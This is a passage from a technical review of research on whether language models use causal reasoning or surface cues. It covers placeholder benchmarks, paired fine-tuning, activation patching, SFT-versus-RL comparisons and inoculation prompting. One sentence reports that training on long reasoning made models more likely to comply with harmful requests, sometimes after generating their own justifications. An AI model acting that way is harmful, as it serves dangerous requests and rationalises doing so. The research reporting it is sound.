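Among the interventional questions, accuracy fell most, from 72.0% to 61.3%, on those about the average treatment effect, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)). These questions ask whether one thing makes another more likely. Claims of this kind also appear directly in ordinary text, as in "smoking causes cancer". Yu and Zhou conclude that the models show little evidence of reasoning about causal structure once the familiar names are gone.

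### What the placeholders change

Yu and Zhou argue that placeholders don't simply make every question harder, because accuracy on observational questions didn't fall. But the models scored only 50.8% on those questions without placeholders, and guessing scores 50%, so accuracy had almost no room to fall. Different starting points also explain part of the difference between the drops on the other two types of question. Interventional accuracy started 11.8 points above chance and fell by 7.6, while counterfactual accuracy started 6 points above chance and fell by 2.7.

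The same problem affects their test on a part of CLadder that uses invented words as variable names. Replacing these words with placeholders made no difference on average, but two of the five small models gave nearly the same answer to every question and the other three scored near chance. The low scores on the original questions are better evidence for Yu and Zhou's view, because these questions are grammatical and have no placeholders, yet the models did worse on them than on questions with familiar names.

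The placeholder questions are not always grammatical. In the coffee item, "drinking" becomes X2 but "drink" stays, so the question contains a symbol that appears nowhere else. Another item concerns patients who may or may not be assigned a drug. Of those not assigned it, 18% take the drug and 30% have freckles. Of those assigned it, 59% take the drug and 29% have freckles. If assignment is random and can affect freckles only through the drug, the estimated effect of taking it is

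(0.29 − 0.30) / (0.59 − 0.18) ≈ −0.02

so the drug doesn't increase the chance of freckles. In the version with placeholders, freckles are X3, but the question as printed asks about X2, which stands for the treatment. This may be a misprint. If the models saw the same text, however, the alteration changed the question. Yu and Zhou acknowledge some awkward grammar but argue that it can't be the main cause, because the gap depends on the type and subject of the question.

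The freckles item also shows how much a model must do under this scoring method. On CLadder, Yu and Zhou compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token of the answer, so the models had to do any calculation without writing out the steps. When they asked the small models to reason in four written steps, 15% to 70% of the outputs contained no usable answer. They limited these outputs to 256 tokens, which may have cut many short.

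The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had smaller gaps than the large models had on average: 3.2 points on CLadder, 15.7 on CRASS and 15.1 on e-CARE. These figures are rough because about 20% of its outputs were unusable. Qwen2.5-14B improved without writing out any reasoning. After seeing five example questions with answers, all using the original names, it scored 72.2% on interventional questions with placeholders. Without examples, it scored 64.0% on the original names. For this model at least, the low placeholder score without examples underestimated what it could do.

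The replacement keeps the numbers that determine the answer on CLadder, but on CRASS and e-CARE, replacing every noun can remove the facts on which the answer depends. Yu and Zhou print no altered items from these two sets, so the following example is invented. Suppose a boy drops a glass on the pavement, and the options are "The glass broke" and "The glass bounced". Under their rule, an X1 drops an X2 on an X3, and the options become "The X2 broke" and "The X2 bounced". If X2 were a ball, the second option would be right. Causal reasoning can't determine the answer because the item no longer specifies the material.

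Other items would still be solvable. If X1 opens X2, we can tell that X2 would otherwise have stayed closed, even without knowing what X2 is. Testing people on the altered items would show how many can still be solved, but Yu and Zhou tested only models.

Models made more errors on e-CARE items with more replaced nouns. Of the models that had answered the original item correctly, an average of 21% got the altered version wrong when it had at most two replaced nouns, and 37% did when it had eight or more. We would expect this if models relied on familiar words, but also if replacing the nouns removed facts needed to answer.

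### Training on both versions

Yu (2026), in *Vernier*, tried to find out whether the placeholder version lacks information or whether the model fails to use information that is there. Yu fine-tuned models on 1,500 CLadder questions, each paired with its placeholder version. Let p₀ be the model's probabilities for the possible answers with the original names, p₁ its probabilities with placeholders, and y the correct answer. The loss for one pair is

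L = −log p₀(y) − log p₁(y) + ½ [KL(p₀ ‖ p₁) + KL(p₁ ‖ p₀)]

where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p · log(p/q) measures how much two distributions differ. The first two terms reward correct answers to each version, and the last rewards agreement between them.

Suppose the correct answer is yes, and the model gives it a probability of 0.9 with the original names and 0.6 with placeholders. The three loss terms are then about 0.11, 0.51 and 0.27. Raising the second probability to 0.9 would remove the third term and most of the second. Without the first two terms, a model could minimise the loss by giving the same answer to everything.

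Yu compared this with other training methods on Qwen2.5-7B. One, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trained the model to reproduce given answers using only the original names. Another, R-Drop, also used only the original names but rewarded the model for giving consistent answers when parts of the network were randomly switched off during training. The CLadder scores come from 200 questions outside the training set, and none of the methods trained on CRASS.

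| Training on CLadder | CLadder, original names | CLadder, placeholders | CLadder gap | CRASS gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 54.5% | 8.0 | 34.0 |
| SFT, original names only | 85.0% | 75.5% | 9.5 | 28.0 |
| R-Drop, original names only | 96.5% | 78.0% | 18.5 | 25.5 |
| Both versions, no agreement term | 88.5% | 87.5% | 1.0 | 27.0 |
| Both versions, full loss | 86.8% | 89.3% | −2.5 | 24.8 |

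The last row averages three training runs, and the other trained models had one run each.

SFT on the original names alone widened the CLadder gap from 8.0 to 9.5 points, and Yu concludes that this training reinforced the model's reliance on names. But an increase of 1.5 points is only three questions out of 200, and accuracy on placeholders rose by 21 points even though the training data contained none. Most of what the model learned therefore didn't depend on the names. R-Drop more than doubled the gap, but it also made the model much better at the placeholder questions.

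A smaller gap can also be misleading. Paired training closed a 4.5-point gap on Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, mainly by lowering accuracy on the original names from 58.5% to 55.0%.

The original CLadder gap was also less certain than the first 200 questions suggested. On 1,000 questions, four models without paired training had gaps of 1.0 to 2.2 points, and all four confidence intervals included zero. The evidence for the rise in accuracy is stronger. Paired training raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on 1,000 placeholder questions from 53.4% to 85.5%, so most of these questions must contain enough information for the model to answer them.

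This doesn't show that the model could already solve them, because it may have learned the method from the 1,500 training pairs. Some of the learning was specific to the placeholders. After paired training with X1, X2 and so on, Qwen2.5-14B scored 92.0% on the original names but 77.5% when the placeholders were VAR_A, VAR_B and so on.

On CRASS, paired training reduced Qwen2.5-7B's gap from 34.0 to 24.8 points. Accuracy with placeholders rose from 50.5% to 62.2%, so some of the original failures can't have been due to missing facts. The rest of the gap could be due to missing facts or to reasoning the model hadn't learned from CLadder. Paired training can't teach a model which noun a placeholder like X2 replaced if the remaining words don't reveal it.

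Yu and Zhou also tested Qwen2.5-7B but left it out of the CRASS average. With the original names, it always chose the same option and scored 32.9%, which they attributed to a limitation of some models of its size. In Yu's test, it scored 84.5% before any training. Yu and Zhou had compared the average probability of the words in each option, whereas Yu compared the probabilities of the tokens that stood for the options. Since the model was the same, the earlier failure probably came from how Yu and Zhou asked for or scored the answer.

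### Probes and activation patching

Yu also looked for the information inside the models by training a linear probe to identify a variable's name, such as "alarm", from the model's activations at the end of a question with the original names. Yu then applied the probe to the placeholder versions. With 12 categories to choose from, it identified the missing name in Qwen2.5-7B 48% of the time before paired training and 69.5% afterwards. This figure should have fallen if the training had worked by erasing the story from the model's representation.

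The result shows that the story remains partly recoverable. In one altered item, for example, "ringing" and "silent" still appear beside the placeholder for "alarm", which makes the name easy to guess. But the correct answer depends on the probabilities in the question rather than the story, and the probe didn't test whether the model had combined those probabilities correctly. A probe also can't show that the model uses the information it finds.

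Activation patching tests more directly whether a model uses the information in its activations. The experimenter runs the model on one input, saves its activations at some point in the network, and copies them into the same point while the model runs on another input. If the output changes, those activations affect the answer. Yu ran the original version of each question, saved the activations at the last token about 80% of the way through the network, and copied them into the run on the placeholder version. In Qwen2.5-7B without paired training, this raised accuracy on placeholders from 53.5% to 60.5%, close to the 61.5% accuracy on the original names.

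Yu repeated the experiment with activations from other questions:

| Source of the copied activations | Same answer as with the original names | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The same question, original names | 97.0% | 60.5% |
| Another question that got the same answer | 96.5% | 62.0% |
| A random other question | 68.5% | 51.0% |
| Another question that got the opposite answer | 17.5% | 41.0% |

Yu concludes that the activations at this point control the answer, and the table supports that. Yu also interprets the results as evidence that the placeholder version still carries the relevant content but the model reads it out wrongly. The second row weakens this interpretation, because activations from an unrelated question worked just as well if the model had given that question the same answer. The activations seem to carry mostly a yes-or-no decision at this point, so copying them copies that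 decision. The copied activations also came from a run with the original names, so they can't show what the model had computed from the placeholders.

A more informative experiment would take an intermediate result, such as the difference between two probabilities, from a run with placeholders and copy it into the model's run on another question. If the second answer changed to match the copied result, the model must have computed that result despite the placeholders. The experiment requires knowing which intermediate results the model computes and where.

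### Predicting errors from internal variables

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments of this kind on tasks for which researchers had already identified at least some of the intermediate steps. The goal was to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer an altered input correctly.

In one task, the model reads a sentence such as "Ann and Ben were working at the shop. Ann decided to give a book to", and has to supply the name that occurs only once. Earlier work had found that models compute an intermediate variable for this, the position of the correct name. Here its value is "second". The method, which they call counterfactual simulation, has four steps:

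1. Find the part of the activations that carries the variable. A search procedure looks for directions in the activations that, when swapped between two sentences, change the output as the variable predicts.
2. Collect ordinary sentences that the model completes correctly, such as one in which Carl and Dora are at the park and Dora gives something to Carl.
3. Copy the variable from the test sentence into the run on each of these. If its value is "second", the model should now answer "Dora" instead of "Carl".
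4. Score the test answer by how reliably this happens.

A high score means the model used the usual variable to answer the test sentence, while a low score suggests it reached its answer another way, which makes an error more likely.

The other tasks were judging whether a price falls within a range, naming the country a city is in, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and following an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. Huang and colleagues altered the inputs in ten ways that left the correct answers unchanged. They compared methods by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows six of the alterations, with the best result from several ways of measuring the model's confidence in its output.

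| Alteration | Model's accuracy, before and after | AUC, output confidence | AUC, probe on last token | AUC, counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names in Chinese | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Different currency | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| City question in Japanese | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Unusual example cities | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
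| Distracting exam option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Reworded Harry Potter question | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten alterations, and its average AUC was 13.84% higher than earlier methods'. Its advantage was smaller in distribution, and on ordinary exam questions the model's own confidence predicted errors slightly better (0.810 against 0.785). A second method, value probing, uses a classifier to measure how clearly the activations indicate one value of the variable. It needs less computation but did worse overall, with an AUC of 0.611 for names in Chinese.

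These results bear on the two explanations that Yu compared. When a model fails a name task in a new language, the usual variable often no longer controls the answer, so the failure starts before the final step of choosing a name. The method can't yet show where failures start in most reasoning. For the exam questions, the known variable is only the position of the chosen option, not the law or algebra behind the choice. To apply the method to CLadder, researchers would first have to find the steps a model uses to answer its questions.

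Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* that researchers may not need causal interventions to make such predictions. They trained small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly. One accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the other also requires them to nest properly. The training data contained no strings like "))((", which only the first rule accepts.

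Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 such models. Using only ordinary strings, they examined the models' attention patterns, which show how strongly a network draws on each earlier token. Some models had a pattern that marked the places where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with this pattern mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. Of the models that followed the rule, 68% had the pattern.

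Li and colleagues then removed the patterns by forcing the networks to attend equally to all earlier tokens. This made models with one version of the pattern follow the nesting rule less, and models with a more common version follow it more. The more common version therefore predicted that a model would follow the rule, even though it made the model follow the rule less. This is consistent with the results of Huang and colleagues, who predicted individual answers from one large model, whereas Li and colleagues predicted which rule each of many small models would follow. A researcher with a single fine-tuned model can't observe which patterns go with which rule across a population of models.

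A model can fail a correlation-breaking test by following a shortcut that it doesn't use on ordinary inputs. In the same experiment, 18 of the 30 single-layer models trained without weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, classified the new strings by their first symbol alone. That rule would score only about 75% on ordinary strings, but these models scored at least 99%, so they must have used a different rule there. Li and colleagues suggest that the first-symbol rule was left over from early training and took effect only on unfamiliar strings.

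### Predicting orbits without learning forces

Fine-tuning can also test what an earlier stage of training taught a model. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on sequences of coordinates from simulated orbits instead of text. It accurately predicted the planets' paths, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. Kepler could do this in the 17th century by describing orbits as ellipses. Newton explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, a law that also applies to many other problems.

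Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law by fine-tuning it on a small set of examples to output the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. A network that already represented the force should have needed few examples, but this one's predictions were poor. The formulas the researchers fitted to those predictions made no physical sense and differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

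They developed a more general version of this test, the inductive bias probe. It repeatedly fine-tunes a model on small artificial datasets in which the label depends only on the state of some system, such as the position of the pieces in the board game Othello. It then measures two quantities on new inputs:

respects state = P(same prediction | same state)

distinguishes state = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

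A model that always gives the same prediction scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second. A model that has learned the board should score high on both, for example by treating alike two games that reach the same position through different moves. Vafa and colleagues found that their Othello models tended to group positions by which moves were legal next. The models had been trained to predict moves, so they had learned a distinction that was enough for that task.

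Vafa and colleagues prefer their test to an ordinary probe because a probe may recover many different descriptions of the state from a network's activations, including ones the network never uses. But their test measures what a model learns easily from a few examples, so a poor result doesn't prove that the model lacks the relevant information.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) accept that the orbit model failed to learn Newton's law, but attribute the failure to how the coordinates were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. The tokens' vectors were random at the start of training, so the network had to learn which intervals were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that in the released model, a linear function of the vectors explained only 86% of the variance in the true coordinates.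 Points on a circular orbit turned into a blurred cloud. Without a planet's precise position, a network can't compute its distance from the sun, which it needs to compute the force.

In a simpler task with one coordinate, the unexplained share of the variance was roughly

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of intervals and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of intervals therefore multiplied the error by about 2.5, and compensating for that took a little more than twice as much data. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise to the training inputs so that small prediction errors would not build up.

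With these changes and a long history of positions, the network learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. It developed representations of Newtonian force only when Liu and colleagues limited it to the most recent positions. The reason is visible in the approximate equation for the next position:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) · Δt²

The acceleration a(t) is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network needs the acceleration to predict the planet's next position from only the last two, but if it is given a long stretch of the orbit, it can extend the ellipse without the acceleration.

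The original network therefore failed because prediction with a long history didn't require it to represent forces, not because of a general limit of transformers. But Liu and colleagues used simpler data than Vafa and colleagues, with a single planet orbiting a fixed sun of constant mass. Finding the force in a network's representations is also weaker evidence than showing that the network uses it when fine-tuned on a new problem.

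## How changes in training alter reliance on shortcuts

The orbit network represented forces only after Liu and colleagues limited how much of each orbit its input included. Changes to fine-tuning can be just as informative, because a single change that moves a model from a shortcut to a better rule shows what had kept the model from learning that rule. Changes to the training signal are the most disputed.

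### Copying answers or earning rewards

SFT trains a model to copy given answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers, an automatic check grades them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. In GRPO, a common version, the model writes several answers to each question. Each answer then has the weight

A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

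where r is its own reward. If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The correct answers get a weight of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from the question.

This procedure doesn't rule out shortcuts, because a rule based on a cue earns the same rewards as one based on a causal factor if the two agree on every training question. Even so, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025) reports a large difference between the two methods. In one of its tasks, a card game called General Points, the model must combine four cards into a formula that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in a later test. Models trained with SFT did well under the old rules but often failed under the new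 ones. Models that received reinforcement learning after some initial SFT did better under the new rules.

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) traced much of this failure to the training prompts. They used General Points and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In the Sokoban training data, the commands were always "up", "down", "left" and "right". Two rules fit this data equally well: write "up" to move up, or write whatever word the prompt assigns to moving up. The tests renamed the commands to show which rule a model had learned.

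A further test showed what the failing models were doing by giving new commands in the prompt while the game accepted only the old ones. A model that ignored the instructions and solved the puzzle with the old commands would therefore do well. The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Old commands | Commands renamed to letters / numbers / mixed symbols | New commands in prompt, only old ones accepted | Larger grid with two boxes |
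|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98% | 0% / 0% / 0% | 93% | 19% |
| SFT on answers, varied commands | 91% | 92% / 89% / 84% | 0% | 9% |
| SFT on written reasoning | 100% | 73% / 80% / 22% | 3% | 28% |
| SFT on written reasoning, varied commands | 100% | 97% / 98% / 100% | 0% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning after brief SFT | 90% | 76% / 69% / 55% | 0% | 10% |

The first model scored zero on renamed commands, although it could still solve the puzzles. Early in training, the models had mostly used the commands specified in the prompt, but they stopped doing so as training went on. Fine-tuning had trained them to treat the instructions as irrelevant.

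To vary the commands, Lin and colleagues assigned four random words to the directions in each training example. As with the random variable names in the transitivity training data, no fixed word could serve as a cue. This restored success on renamed commands but didn't help with larger puzzles, where the models needed better planning. Written reasoning helped with the larger puzzles, and in General Points it also made Qwen much better at using new card values, even without varied prompts. When face cards counted as 5, success rose from 23% with answers alone to 90% with reasoning.

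These results weaken the claim that SFT is bound to memorise, but the comparison with reinforcement learning is less clear. The base models rarely earned rewards in these games, so Lin and colleagues trained them on written reasoning for ten steps before reinforcement learning. Llama-3.1-8B still reached only 43% on ordinary Sokoban puzzles after reinforcement learning, which makes it a weak baseline. The SFT models also benefited indirectly from reinforcement learning, because their reasoning examples came from a Qwen3-8B model already trained that way on the same tasks. The researchers chose each model's best checkpoint using an average that included the out-of-distribution scores, so a developer without those tests may get worse results.

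### Longer training and more solutions

Two later studies examined whether SFT had been evaluated fairly. Both trained models on mathematics and tested them on other subjects. Neither reversed a known cue, so their results measure how broadly a skill transfers, not whether a model has abandoned a particular shortcut.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long written solutions. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics, little better elsewhere, and worse at following instructions. With more training, performance on many of the other tests fell, then rose above its original level.

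Repeating problems helped more than seeing new ones. On graduate-level science questions, the model scored 44.1% before fine-tuning. One pass through all the problems raised this to 46.8%. Eight passes through an eighth of them, with the same number of training steps and the same batch size, raised it to 59.9%. Stopping training early can therefore make SFT look worse than it is, as it can with BERT on HANS.

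The content of the solutions mattered too. Training on long solutions to a simple arithmetic game raised the science score to 53.0%, compared with 48.3% for short solutions to varied mathematics problems. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned general habits, such as checking a step and going back if it fails. Weaker models seemed to imitate the length of the solutions more than these habits. Models trained on long reasoning also became more likely to comply with harmful requests, sometimes after generating reasons to do so.

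Reinforcement learning typically produces many solutions to each problem, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) often uses one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, compared the two methods with matched amounts of data. In their main experiment, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on tests outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem did worse. The gap nearly closed when SFT used as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000. It disappeared when SFT also used about 98,000 incorrect solutions, matching the total number reinforcement learning had produced. The researchers suggest that failed solutions still contain useful steps.

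The best SFT model outperformed the model trained with reinforcement learning, but 90% of the solutions it was trained on came from the reinforcement learning model. As in Lin and colleagues' experiments, SFT caught up partly by imitating what reinforcement learning had produced.

Hou and colleagues think larger datasets help because they include more of the rare ways to solve a problem. In a simplified one-layer transformer, they assume that each question has K correct methods, one common and the rest rare. Their theorem shows that, for large K, supervised fine-tuning is highly accurate on new problems that need a method making up at least 1/log K of the training data, but at most 50% accurate on those that need a method making up 1/K or less. Reinforcement learning does well on both because its reward treats all correct answers alike. The theorem doesn't explain how a reward could discourage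 a shortcut that gives the right answer throughout training, because it covers only valid methods.

Answer format may also explain some of the gap. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options per question, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.2% before training, 45.7% after reinforcement learning and 1.1% after SFT on solutions from the larger Qwen3-14B. Since guessing would score about 10%, the 1.1% probably means that the grading program could rarely find a usable answer, rather than that the model had lost its knowledge.

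### Reinforcement learning on causal graphs

*Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on problems about causal graphs. Each problem describes ten variables with values 0 or 1, the arrows between them, and the probability of each variable given its causes. The variables have names such as v3, so a model can't rely on a familiar story. It must calculate a probability to within 0.01. The questions are the same three kinds as CLadder's: observational (here called association), interventional and counterfactual. A counterfactual question might ask how likely a particular value of v1 would have been if we had set v2 to 1, given that we observed v3 = 0.

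Interventions are usually easiest here because the problem supplies the whole causal model. Setting a variable, unlike observing it, doesn't require the language model to update the probabilities of the variable's causes.

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on 8,000 questions of each kind, using 80 causal models, and tested them on 200 others. The RLVR models wrote out their reasoning, while the SFT models in the main comparison had to give the probability immediately. An appendix adds a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on written reasoning, which the researchers obtained by sampling 32 solutions per problem from the original model and keeping the correct ones.

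| Model size and training | Intervention | Association | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, SFT on answers | 56.4% | 36.0% | 10.7% |
| 3 billion, RLVR | 50.0% | 26.3% | 7.0% |
| 7 billion, SFT on answers | 58.2% | 40.4% | 15.3% |
| 7 billion, SFT on written reasoning | 75.8% | 40.4% | 10.3% |
| 7 billion, RLVR | 90.4% | 57.4% | 13.6% |
| 32 billion, SFT on answers | 69.8% | 48.0% | 18.1% |
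| 32 billion, RLVR | 97.4% | 78.0% | 16.4% |

On intervention questions, 7-billion-parameter models trained with RLVR scored about 32 points higher than those trained with SFT on answers. Written reasoning alone accounted for nearly 18 of those points, but for none of RLVR's 17-point advantage on association questions. Reasoning also accounted for a large part of the advantage at 32 billion parameters. Without any fine-tuning, the largest model scored 89.4% on interventions when it could reason, compared with 69.8% after SFT on answers.

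The rest of the advantage may not come from the reward. RLVR generated about 1.9 million solutions (7,500 steps, eight problems per step, 32 solutions per problem). The SFT examples came from at most 256,000 attempts, all by the untrained model, which seldom solved the hardest problems. Hou and colleagues' results suggest that a difference of this size matters. A comparison with equal numbers of solutions would show how much of the advantage remains.

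RLVR changed how the larger models reasoned. On the hardest intervention problems, the 7-billion-parameter model summed out variables a few at a time in 97.5% of its solutions, up from 40%. Across all the intervention problems, the share of its solutions with errors in the probability formulas fell from 40% to 16%. These figures come from samples of 80 solutions that another language model, o4-mini, labelled. A researcher checked 30 of the labels for formula errors and agreed with 25.

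Training on one kind of question also improved scores on others. After RLVR on counterfactuals alone, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 86.3% on interventions, up from 51.0% before training. But RLVR didn't always beat SFT. When the training questions were about interventions, SFT with written reasoning scored slightly higher than RLVR on association questions (42.1% against 39.7%).

The smallest model learned something closer to a shortcut. Before RLVR, it attempted a calculation in most of its solutions to intervention problems but rarely succeeded. Afterwards, about 80% of its solutions contained no calculation. It scored 89.8% on intervention problems with one or two relevant variables and only 8.6% on those with three or four. Lu and colleagues suggest that it stopped calculating because its calculations so often failed. Training it for four times as many steps raised its overall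 score on interventions by only two points.

A shortcut may also have affected the counterfactual results. In many problems, the observation and the intervention don't noticeably change the answer, so a model can ignore them and still be right. Lu and colleagues left these problems out of the scores above, which reduced the counterfactual test set from 8,000 questions to 712. The largest RLVR model scored 73.3% on the full set but 16.4% on those 712. If the training questions were similar, a model that ignored the observation and the intervention would have earned the full reward about nine times in ten.

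The remaining questions may also be harder for other reasons. The standard method for counterfactuals builds two linked copies of the causal graph, one for what happened and one for what would have happened. Lu and colleagues found no solution that attempted this, and describing the method in the prompt barely helped. The training method mattered more on simpler counterfactual problems that the models could often solve. On these problems, where causes fully determine their effects, the 7-billion-parameter RLVR model scored 84.9% and its SFT counterpart 61.1%.

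### Taking the names out of the problem

Changing the data can remove a cue without changing the training signal. Unlike paired-name training, which keeps the original names alongside the placeholders, causality-aware post-training removes the names altogether. Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, describe a question as the product of two things: its events, such as a husband setting an alarm, and its logical structure. Only the structure should determine the answer. Their method has four steps:

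1. GPT-4o-mini, a larger system's cheaper version from OpenAI, finds the events in each training question and its solution, guided by two or three examples.
2. It replaces each event with a symbol. "The husband sets the alarm" might become "symbol 1 = 1".
3. A program assigns a random capital letter to each symbol, so that no letter goes with a particular answer across the dataset.
4. The model learns from the rewritten examples by ordinary SFT. Test questions go through the same rewriting before the model sees them.

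The random letters avoid a weakness of Corr2Cause, which uses the same few letters in every problem. Gui and Ji tested the method with Qwen2.5-3B on CLadder and on PrOntoQA, a set of deduction problems. They used three versions of each test: one with familiar events, one with events swapped so that the statements contradict common sense, and one with random strings as names.

| Task and training data | Text | Familiar | Swapped | Random strings |
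|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA, 100 examples, answers only | original | 99.8% | 61.5% | 71.3% |
| | letters | 89.0% | 83.8% | 88.8% |
| PrOntoQA, 90% of the data, answers only | original | 100.0% | 58.0% | 77.3% |
| | letters | 99.3% | 91.5% | 95.5% |
| CLadder, 100 examples, written reasoning | original | 68.0% | 68.9% | 62.7% |
| | letters | 76.0% | 78.0% | 69.4% |
| CLadder, 90% of the data, written reasoning | original | 95.4% | 95.7% | 88.1% |
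| | letters | 93.1% | 94.6% | 88.6% |

On PrOntoQA, ordinary fine-tuning with far more data didn't help with swapped events. The additional examples still agreed with common sense, so the model could keep relying on it. On CLadder, the benefit of the letters almost disappeared with more data. The models' scores on familiar and swapped events were already similar there, so the method may have helped mainly by making a small training set easier to learn from.

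With only 100 training examples, replacing names with letters lowered accuracy on familiar PrOntoQA problems by nearly 11 points. Some of the drop may have occurred because the names had helped the model, since common sense gives the right answer on familiar problems. Mistakes in the rewriting may account for the rest. Gui and Ji also warn that the method can remove context that a task needs, which would be a serious problem for questions like those in CRASS.

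The method also rewrites the test questions, so its results reflect the whole procedure and not just the fine-tuned model. The model can't rely on names it never sees, so testing it on the original text would show whether training reduced its tendency to use names or the rewriting merely hid them.

### Averaging over the source of a review

Causal fine-tuning is meant to make the model itself separate the cue from the rest of the text. Yu and colleagues based an experiment on their Amazon reviews example, inserting strings such as "amazon.xxx" or "yelp.yyy" into reviews. The string agreed with the sentiment label 90% of the time in training, but as little as 10% of the time in the tests.

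The method keeps a frozen copy of pretrained BERT alongside the copy it fine-tunes, and learns a set of features, C, that both copies represent in the same way. Features common to both should be less likely to reflect a correlation peculiar to the fine-tuning data. A second set of features, Φ, comes from BERT's input layer and captures details such as individual words. A small network then predicts the label from C and Φ together.

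To make a prediction, the method keeps the review's own C but replaces its Φ with values from other reviews, and averages the results:

P(Y | do(X = x)) ≈ (1/K) · Σ P(Y | C, Φₖ)

where the sum runs over K = 20 borrowed values Φₖ. Suppose that C suggests a somewhat negative review, and that the network gives a 60% chance of a positive label with the Amazon string and 20% with the Yelp string. If half of the borrowed values come from each source, the prediction is 40% whichever string the review contains. This only works if the string affects Φ and not C. Yu and colleagues present their causal model as a guide for designing the method, not as a description of how people write reviews.

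| Method | String agrees with label 90% of the time | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 91.4 | 64.8 | 37.8 |
| Weight averaging | 91.3 | 69.6 | 47.4 |
| Causal fine-tuning | 90.6 | 70.1 | 49.2 |
| C only | 91.1 | 66.8 | 42.3 |
| Φ only | 89.8 | 51.2 | 12.6 |

The scores are F1, averaged over five runs. The two outer columns match the earlier example of the director's name, where the difference between the ordinary and reversed scores was 0.80s, with s being the share of reviews on which the model followed the cue. If we treat F1 as accuracy, s is about 0.67 for ordinary SFT, 0.52 for causal fine-tuning and 0.97 for the model that used only Φ. By this rough estimate, causal fine-tuning reduced reliance on the string, but the model still followed it in about half of its predictions.

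Weight averaging, which averages the network's parameters from several points in training and uses no causal model, did almost as well, with an s of about 0.55. In another experiment, where common words such as "the" served as the cue, weight averaging did better than causal fine-tuning on the reversed tests. Causal fine-tuning had a small advantage only when Yu and colleagues made the cue stronger. They also found that its advantage over ordinary SFT disappeared with enough training data. To test the mechanism more directly, they used the fine-tuned model for both views instead of comparing it with the frozen copy, and the score on the reversed test fell to 37.2, about the same as ordinary SFT. The comparison with the pretrained model therefore contributes to the improvement, though simpler methods can achieve much of it.

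### Steering the model away from a known cue

People can break a correlation by editing reviews to change their verdicts, but this takes a lot of work. Two other methods leave the training examples and labels unchanged and require knowing what the cue is.

Inoculation prompting tells the model to use the cue during training. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned a model on restaurant reviews in which mentions of ambiance were correlated with higher ratings. They added an instruction to the training prompts saying that reviews mentioning ambiance should get higher ratings, and removed it for the test. On reviews where this correlation was reversed, the model was more accurate than one trained without the instruction.

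This is probably because the instruction already makes the model favour the cue, which leaves less for training to change. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient on the correct label's score has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that label. If the instruction raises p from 0.6 to 0.9 on a review that fits the cue, the gradient's magnitude falls from 0.4 to 0.1. This explanation fits another finding by Wichers and colleagues, that instructions work better when they elicit the unwanted behaviour more strongly before fine-tuning. But a smaller gradient also provides less training signal for learning anything else from that review, including how to identify the opinion it expresses.

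Another possible explanation is that the model learns to behave in a new way only when it sees the instruction, which appears in every training prompt and in none of the test prompts. Removing the instruction would then weaken everything the model had learned, good or bad. The shortcut would seem to have disappeared, but the model would still use it when the instruction was present. A fair control would fine-tune another model with an irrelevant instruction and remove that instruction for the test. If this worked equally well, the mention of ambiance couldn't explain the improvement. Testing the first model with its original instruction, and with similar ones, would show how easily the shortcut returns.

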